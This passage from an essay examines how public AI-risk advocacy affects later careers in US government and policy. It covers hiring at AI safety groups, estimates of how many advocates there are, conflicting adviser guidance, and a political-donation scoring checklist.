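The center also opened the Frontier Security Institute, a Washington organisation to help the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress understand advanced AI. Its director, Isaac Harris, had spent 23 years in the Navy and commanded a destroyer. He had advised the defense secretary on China and technology security and worked for the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Jeremy Pelter, the chief operating officer, had been acting commerce secretary, running the department that later dropped Burns. The research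 director came from RAND, according to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026). Later that month the center hired Phil Lau, a former Google executive, to run its operations (Center for AI Safety, 2026).

Some of these jobs are only loosely advocacy. The institute's first projects are about securing advanced models and how military users should test them, which someone vetting a former employee could easily count as national security experience. Harris and Pelter also have long careers in government, so if either wanted to return, a few years at an AI safety group would be a small part of their record, whereas it would be most of the record of someone who had joined straight from university.

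Other advocacy groups have recruited similar people. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, is a former congressman and former acting under secretary of defense. The group's senior vice president of government affairs was a senator's chief of staff, and its policy director was a fellow at a Washington think tank, according to its *Team* page. Mark Beall was the first AI policy director at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and now directs lobbying for the AI Policy Network, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Mark Beall, Jr*.

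Some recruits come from outside government and industry. In *About Me*, Nick Beckstead describes moving from philosophy at Oxford to grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, and then becoming policy lead at the Center for AI Safety. He later founded the Secure AI Project, which campaigns for state AI safety laws. Unlike most advocates, he had helped decide which AI safety projects to fund before he needed funding for his own, which gave him an advantage.

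These careers suggest that officials become advocates but hardly any advocates become officials. Part of that impression comes from which employers publish staff biographies. Advocacy groups advertise their staff's government experience on their websites because it impresses lawmakers and donors. Congressional offices and federal agencies rarely publish biographies of junior staff, so a lobbyist who went to work for a senator would be much harder to find. Advocacy groups also don't announce which officials turned down their job offers.

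### Fewer than 60 full-time advocates

There are so few AI risk advocates that even complete records would support few firm conclusions. In 2025, as his center was running out of money, Green-Lowe estimated that the United States had about 56 full-time advocates working on AI governance and about 203 researchers. He used organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles, counted some people as half-time, and divided managers and support staff between the two groups. He left out government employees, most professors, people doing technical safety research and his own staff of ten.

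Green-Lowe used the figures to argue that donors should fund more advocacy, and he did not publish the list of names behind them. He acknowledged that he had probably put some people in the wrong category and missed some organisations. The number has probably grown since. Americans for Responsible Innovation alone now lists about 30 people, although they include interns, researchers and a scheduler as well as lobbyists.

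The large share of research jobs helps explain where the Center for AI Policy's staff went. By Green-Lowe's figures, research made up 78% of the jobs in American AI governance outside government. If four people had taken jobs at random from that pool, there would have been a 38% chance that all four ended up in research. The number of research jobs could therefore account for the staff's moves out of lobbying, even without burnout or rejection by advocacy groups.

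In such a small field, reputations also spread by word of mouth. A think tank director hiring for AI policy may well have met an applicant who spent two years in Washington, or can call someone who has. This makes the written record less important and helps advocates whom people liked working with, but anyone who made an enemy has few other places to apply.

A statistical study would need far more people than the field contains. If 50% of applicants without an advocacy record got the policy jobs they wanted, compared with 40% of equally good applicants with one, that would be a serious penalty. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, a researcher would need nearly 400 applicants in each group, about seven times as many advocates as Green-Lowe counted.

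Even then, the researcher would need to know what the advocates would have done otherwise. Green-Lowe has a law degree from Harvard and had worked as a product safety litigator. Without the center, he might have earned more at a law firm, or he might never have found a job in AI safety. His present job does not show whether his record helped him, hurt him, or made no difference.

McAdam could compare the Freedom Summer volunteers with people who had signed up but stayed at home. The nearest equivalent for AI would be people who turned down jobs at groups such as the Center for AI Policy, or who were narrowly rejected. The groups may still have those names in their hiring files.

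## What career advisers say, and where they disagree

Nobody has made that comparison yet, so people deciding whether to speak out about AI risk mostly rely on career advisers. The advisers draw on their own experience and on conversations with people who have policy jobs, so they hear more about what helped successful applicants than about why others were rejected.

Most of the advisers tell newcomers to write, meet people and be careful with party politics. They disagree about how often employers look up an applicant's past and how much someone should give up to keep a government career possible.

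### Writing in public

80,000 Hours recommends advocacy to people who are pragmatic, communicate well and have some relevant experience. Its guide cites a survey in which AI safety leaders picked advocacy as the most under-resourced part of the field relative to its importance. This suggests the work is needed, but it doesn't show what happens to advocates who later want a different job.

The guide passes on experts' advice to build a track record of drawing attention to AI safety, for instance on Twitter, in a newsletter or through press coverage. The tone should depend on the job. Someone who hopes to lobby legislators should sound professional and show detailed knowledge of AI news. They should also expect scrutiny of their social media if they apply for jobs in government or Congress. Someone who prefers grassroots campaigning should try to reach a wider audience.

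80,000 Hours suggests that newcomers without the right experience spend about a year in a job such as legislative staffing, public relations or advocacy on another issue. It argues that starting in government keeps more options open, because moving from government into advocacy is typically easier than the reverse. Its guide gives no figures for this, and published staff biographies are too incomplete to confirm it.

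Advisers also tell people who want to work in government to write. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* advises them to become known for understanding policy, partly by writing online. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, says in *FAQs and General Advice on AI Policy Careers* that no formal credential would assure him an applicant could add value, so written work counts for a lot.

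In a guide for Washington interns on the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Launchpad* (2026), Jarom Gordon recommends policy memos as the most widely useful writing sample, because nearly every employer wants to see whether an applicant can explain a complex issue and present options. An op-ed demanding a halt to AI development demonstrates a different skill, so his advice does not extend to campaigning. In Pielke's terms, the op-ed is the work of an issue advocate, and many of these jobs need an honest broker. A campaigner can partly make up for this by writing a memo that fairly describes the policies they oppose.

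Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told Horizon that people without credentials can now contribute to the public debate and that congressional staff sometimes invite them in. He warned that people who don't seem to take the staff's job or time seriously can lose much of their credibility with them.

Chilson also believes that engineers who were optimistic about technology tended to go into industry while the pessimists went into policy, where many of them proposed laws as if courts and regulators would execute them like code. A gatekeeper who thinks this way won't be surprised that an applicant worries about AI. The applicant will do better if they can explain how a state attorney general might read a bill they support differently from the people who wrote it.

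### Keeping a low profile

About a dozen US policy professionals gave more cautious advice in a series of talks for people considering policy careers. The advice included being very careful about anything that could irreversibly harm their reputation or slow down a security clearance, and usually keeping a low profile online to keep options open. People who really didn't want to censor themselves were told they could become advocates or journalists instead. The speakers are anonymous, so it is unclear how many of them held this view or which jobs they had in mind.

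The advice to write and the advice to keep a low profile mostly concern different kinds of posts, so they conflict less than they seem to. A careful article about chip exports can make its writer better known without much risk, while an insult aimed at the president is risky and shows no skill. Still, nobody can keep a low profile while becoming known for writing about policy. The opportunities missed by staying silent are also as hard to see as the harm from speaking, since an applicant who never published won't find out which official would have read the article and called.

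Fifield (2019), in *Building a Social Media Presence that Will Boost Your Career*, argued against a "better safe than sorry" approach for professionals in general, but acknowledged that many employers are scared to hire someone who has more followers than the organisation does. A large audience can therefore count against an applicant even if the employer agrees with every post.

ClearanceJobs gives a narrower warning to people who already hold a clearance. It says they can take part in political debate, but that readers can easily mistake exaggeration for extremism, and that people can't deny the wording of a written post. AI advocates therefore have reason to avoid writing that someone should "shut down" a data center, which could refer to a law or to sabotage.

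Todd Moss, a former State Department official who runs an energy think tank, makes a different case for discretion in the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *How to shape policy from outside government*. Most of his policy work consists of one- or two-page memos that he writes for a particular official and never publishes. He wants officials to treat the resulting change as their own, and he warns that outsiders who ruin a relationship by being too public can't repair it. Moss also publishes a good deal, mainly to build his network, and says he has kept some things private unnecessarily. His argument is about getting policies adopted rather than getting hired, though a reputation for discretion may help with both.

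The advisers' own interests probably affect what they recommend. Horizon places fellows with both parties and depends on access to their offices, which gives it a reason to favor discretion. 80,000 Hours wants more people to work in advocacy and advertises jobs in it.

### The donation checklist

The most precise advice is about political donations. Donations to American candidates are public and searchable by name. Filan (2025), in *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates*, relayed a warning from several people in AI governance that applicants accidentally rule themselves out of policy jobs by giving a candidate less than $10. A reply to Filan listed exceptions, including people who already have a permanent online record of criticising the other party. They have less to lose by donating. Similarly, a scientist who has publicly endorsed a protest may lose little more by joining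 it.

*Considerations around career costs of political donations* (2025) is an attempt to quantify those costs. Zach Stein-Perlman shared the guide on a forum for effective altruists without naming its author, a technical person who consulted roughly seven policy people.

The guide is mainly for technical people who don't plan to work in government but might do valuable work there one day. They take a quiz about their skills, politics and past. The guide's advice to anyone who scores at least 11 is to give nothing to Democrats and consider joining the Trump administration now.

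Three of the deductions concern AI safety. A person loses one point for an obvious public affiliation with effective altruism or AI safety, another for having worked at a strongly affiliated institution, and a third if that institution is "doomer-coded" or not widely respected for its technical work.

Take a 32-year-old US citizen with a PhD and good work habits who has spent two years at a major AI lab, could probably get a security clearance and is willing to serve.

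| Checklist item | Points |
|---|---|
| Expects to be able to get a security clearance | +2 |
| Is willing to work in the Trump administration, despite lower pay and less job security | +3 |
| Can work respectfully with people across the political spectrum | +1 |
| Has at least two years' experience at a major AI lab | +1 |
| Answers emails, turns up to meetings and keeps commitments | +1 |
| Reliably produces good work | +1 |
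| Finds creative ways to get things done in confusing situations | +1 |
| Is at least 30 | +1 |
| Has a PhD or similar seniority | +1 |
| Is a US citizen | +1 |
| **Score without an AI safety record** | **13** |
| Is publicly affiliated with effective altruism or AI safety | −1 |
| Has worked at a strongly affiliated institution | −1 |
| That institution is "doomer-coded" | −1 |
| **Score with all three deductions** | **10** |

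The three deductions bring the score below 11. The guide uses the score to advise people on whether to hold back donations to stay eligible, so a score below 11 doesn't mean that the government would reject the person. It advises someone with 13 points to give nothing to Democrats, but someone with 10 is free to give unless another of the guide's rules applies, because the author thinks they are less likely to be needed in government. The guide still suggests that anyone with at least 8 points talk to an adviser if they could be excited about working in the administration.

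The quiz isn't meant for people who are already serious about a policy career and open to working in a Republican administration, or for students who haven't decided. The guide advises both groups not to donate, except for some larger donors, who it says should give only to Republicans.

The weights show what the author thinks vetters care about. A $25 donation to Hillary Clinton in 2016 subtracts three points, as much as all the AI safety deductions combined. Giving $1,000 to Kamala Harris in 2024 subtracts five, while a very anti-Trump statement in a newspaper subtracts only one. Enthusiasm for Trump's agenda, Republican convictions and connections, and ease with the party's culture can add up to eight points, and leading an organisation adds three.

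By these weights, a conservative who has worked in AI safety for years fares much better than a Democratic donor who has never mentioned the subject. This fits the contested appointments, in which gatekeepers seemed to judge first which side a person was on.

But the weights are one person's judgments. Reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether an item's weight was too high or too low, which the author took as a sign of having combined their views fairly well, but it could equally mean that nobody knows the right weight. The author also admits that some factors multiply rather than add, which matters most when one gatekeeper has a veto. If the White House won't accept anyone from a particular organisation, a PhD and prompt emails won't make up for having worked there.

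The guide also estimates that giving more than $10,000 to Democrats makes it about 20% harder to become a career civil servant. Seven policy people could hardly have noticed the success rate fall from, say, 50% to 40%, so the figure is best read as "some effect, but not a huge one".

### Whether anyone checks

Some people doubt that employers look at donations. *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* is a post about a New York politician who wrote a state AI safety law. One commenter on it called effective altruists "far too paranoid" and said that in practice nobody looks. Another commenter replied that some people who hire for the government are legally required to do background checks, although these are not supposed to cover donations. They had also looked up other people's donations out of interest. The first commenter then apparently softened their position by "maybe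 20% or so".

The advisers were probably thinking of different employers. Most hiring managers have no reason to search a donation database, and even according to the guide Stein-Perlman shared, systematic checks are unlikely when filling career posts. But White House vetters look at donations, and seem to care about them more than about party registration or public statements. Donations are also easier to find than an old speech. An advocate who has only given podcast interviews may therefore face less risk from a hurried vetter than someone who once donated $25, but not less risk from a reporter.

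Advisers also disagree about how long a record matters. *Advice for undergraduates interested in US policy* draws on its authors' years in Washington and on anonymous advice from about 20 policy professionals. It lists activities that can mark a student as partisan, including campaign work, party registration, a donation of a few dollars and a degree in a subject associated with the left. But it tells students not to be alarmed, because these signals fade and many policy employers hardly care about them. The donation guide relays a story that a $25 donation to Clinton kept someone out of a fairly important political appointment years later.

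Both can be right, because the donation guide's author had heard many such stories about political appointees and none about career civil servants. The stories also spread unevenly, since someone who lost a job over a $25 donation has a good story to tell, while someone hired despite one may never learn that it came up.

The guide's most important claim for AI advocates is that public ties to effective altruism or AI safety might be a bigger barrier to government work than party affiliation, and that this was already true under Biden. The guide gives no examples, and the public cases from the Biden years are mixed. Paul Christiano got his post despite objections to such ties, and Horizon's fellows kept finding placements. The claim could still be true of people who never got far enough for reporters to notice them.

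### Different jobs, different advice

Much of the remaining conflict disappears once the advice is sorted by the job a person wants.

| Target job | What to do first | Tone of public statements | Party ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political appointee | Build a reputation and contacts in policy circles | Compatible with the president's agenda | Choose a party, and give nothing to the other |
| Career civil servant | Gain expertise and, if possible, a clearance | Professional | Formally irrelevant; a greater risk for leadership posts than for technical ones |
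| Congressional staff member | Take an internship or fellowship, or work on a campaign | Professional, because offices may scrutinise posts | Nearly always necessary, and switching is rare |
| Think tank researcher | Publish, and learn to write short memos | Knowledgeable but willing to learn | Depends on the think tank |
| Lobbyist for an advocacy group | Work in a legislature or on another campaign | Tailored to lawmakers | Experience with a party can be a qualification |
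| Grassroots organiser | Volunteer, and build an audience | Aimed at the general public | Depends on the campaign |

The hardest choice is what to do first. Following the advice to write online creates a public record before the first government job, while following the advice to start in government postpones that record. A newcomer can do both by publishing analysis first and campaigning later, if at all. That order suits someone who wants to be a congressional staffer, but it would waste the time of a gifted organiser who doesn't want to work in an office. According to the donation guide, nearly everyone the author knew who got a good government role had first tried to establish themselves in policy circles, so waiting for an invitation is a poor plan.

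80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* warns that people can lose flexibility by becoming too closely associated with one party or set of issues, though it adds that this can often be worth it. The warning about issues applies directly to someone known only for AI risk. *Politics is an EA blindspot* argues that staying nonpartisan has greater drawbacks than many people realise, because campaign work is a common route into a future administration. The donation guide makes a similar point about Dean Ball, whose career at conservative think tanks did not keep open the option of working in a Democratic administration.

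According to the guide, giving to both parties doesn't make a donor neutral. To make up for past donations to the wrong party, a person would probably need to have had a convincing change of heart, never have switched parties before, and give the new party about five times as much as they gave the old one.

In a discussion of the guide on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, one commenter suggested that people in AI safety regularly give to sympathetic candidates from both parties. Vetters might then learn to recognise them as single-issue donors and stop treating a donation as proof of party loyalty. Another commenter thought the practice would never become common enough, because most people care more about their party than about any one issue. Even if it did, vetters may not change their view in time to help someone applying for a job next year.

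### Candor and caution

Some disagreements are about what a career is for, and would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Stein-Perlman thinks the good that large donations do strongly outweighs the drawbacks for almost every donor. The guide's anonymous author goes further in one respect, and has some sympathy for the view that withholding a donation to please a future administration resembles giving in to blackmail.

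80,000 Hours warns advocates about bad meetings and broken laws, but also warns that too much caution can lead them to play down a serious problem. Its guide to government jobs describes a related danger, that officials may accidentally suggest someone is managing AI's risks when nobody is. An expert who softens every warning to stay employable could give the same false impression.

Nate Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued in a 2025 essay that people who work on AI policy should tell officials what they actually fear, without sounding ashamed of it. In his view, listeners notice embarrassment, so an expert who seems embarrassed to talk about extinction encourages them to think it is a silly worry.

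The evidence partly supports Soares. Newcomers at the Harvard event about his book didn't dismiss the speaker, readers didn't dismiss the frightened climate professor, and congressional offices met with the Center for AI Policy hundreds of times. But none of this shows that an official who finds a warning persuasive would hire the person who gave it. Soares also leads an organisation known for this warning, so candor is less of a career risk for him than for a junior civil servant.

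An applicant may be able to follow both Soares and Moss, because Soares advises on what to tell an official and Moss on what to publish. Saying plainly in a meeting that AI could kill everyone leaves much less of a record than saying it in a newspaper. People whose influence depends on a public audience, such as organisers and most newsletter writers, can't follow both.

Caution about donations could also put off some gatekeepers. One LessWrong commenter argued that when people decide not to donate because it might hurt their career, they are behaving like stereotypical Democrats, which some people on the right would dislike more than the donation itself. The commenter cited Richard Hanania, a controversial writer who gained influence on the right without censoring himself.

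Others replied that Hanania doesn't work in government and that Republican staffers calculate just as carefully, though more by instinct. They have the better argument about jobs, since one famous writer is poor evidence of how federal managers hire. But one critic of the example thought the world would be worse if everyone censored themselves as much as Washington careers encourage them to.

A reader of the Moss interview defended protest more directly. Germans with ME/CFS and long Covid had held nationwide protests, which the reader considered crucial to winning a research program worth €50 million a year. The reader thought good relationships with officials achieve little without outside pressure. If so, a movement whose members all protect their job prospects will have well-placed insiders but too little public pressure to support them. However, patients who protest for research money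 don't usually want jobs at the research ministry, so their success is weak evidence of how much protesting harms a career.

The donation guide suggests that the best candidates for government jobs could refrain from donating while the rest donate. Its author finds it hard to imagine the government needing more than about 40 people from the field, or about 5% of those qualified, for crucial jobs while still being very picky about their pasts. The same reasoning would leave most people free to advocate. But it depends on people judging correctly whether they belong to the 5%, and the author concedes that a government in a hurry might want many more people without relaxing its standards. The estimate also predates the White House's greater interest in AI risk in autumn 2026.

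80,000 Hours suggests that people who expect the most important decisions about AI within three to five years should probably move into AI work sooner, while still building some general experience. By the logic of Morris's model, they also have less reason to hold back a warning than people who expect those decisions in the 2040s.

The guide's author is skeptical of people who say they must stay neutral but have no plans to enter government. They decline to donate, which saves them money, but the author doesn't see them take other steps towards neutrality. Advocates who keep quiet about AI to protect their chances of a government job can likewise ask whether they are doing anything else to get one. The author thinks a person can get established in policy circles in six to twelve months. Someone who has kept quiet for three years, but has not applied for a government job or met anybody who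 could offer one, has given up advocacy for a career they aren't pursuing.
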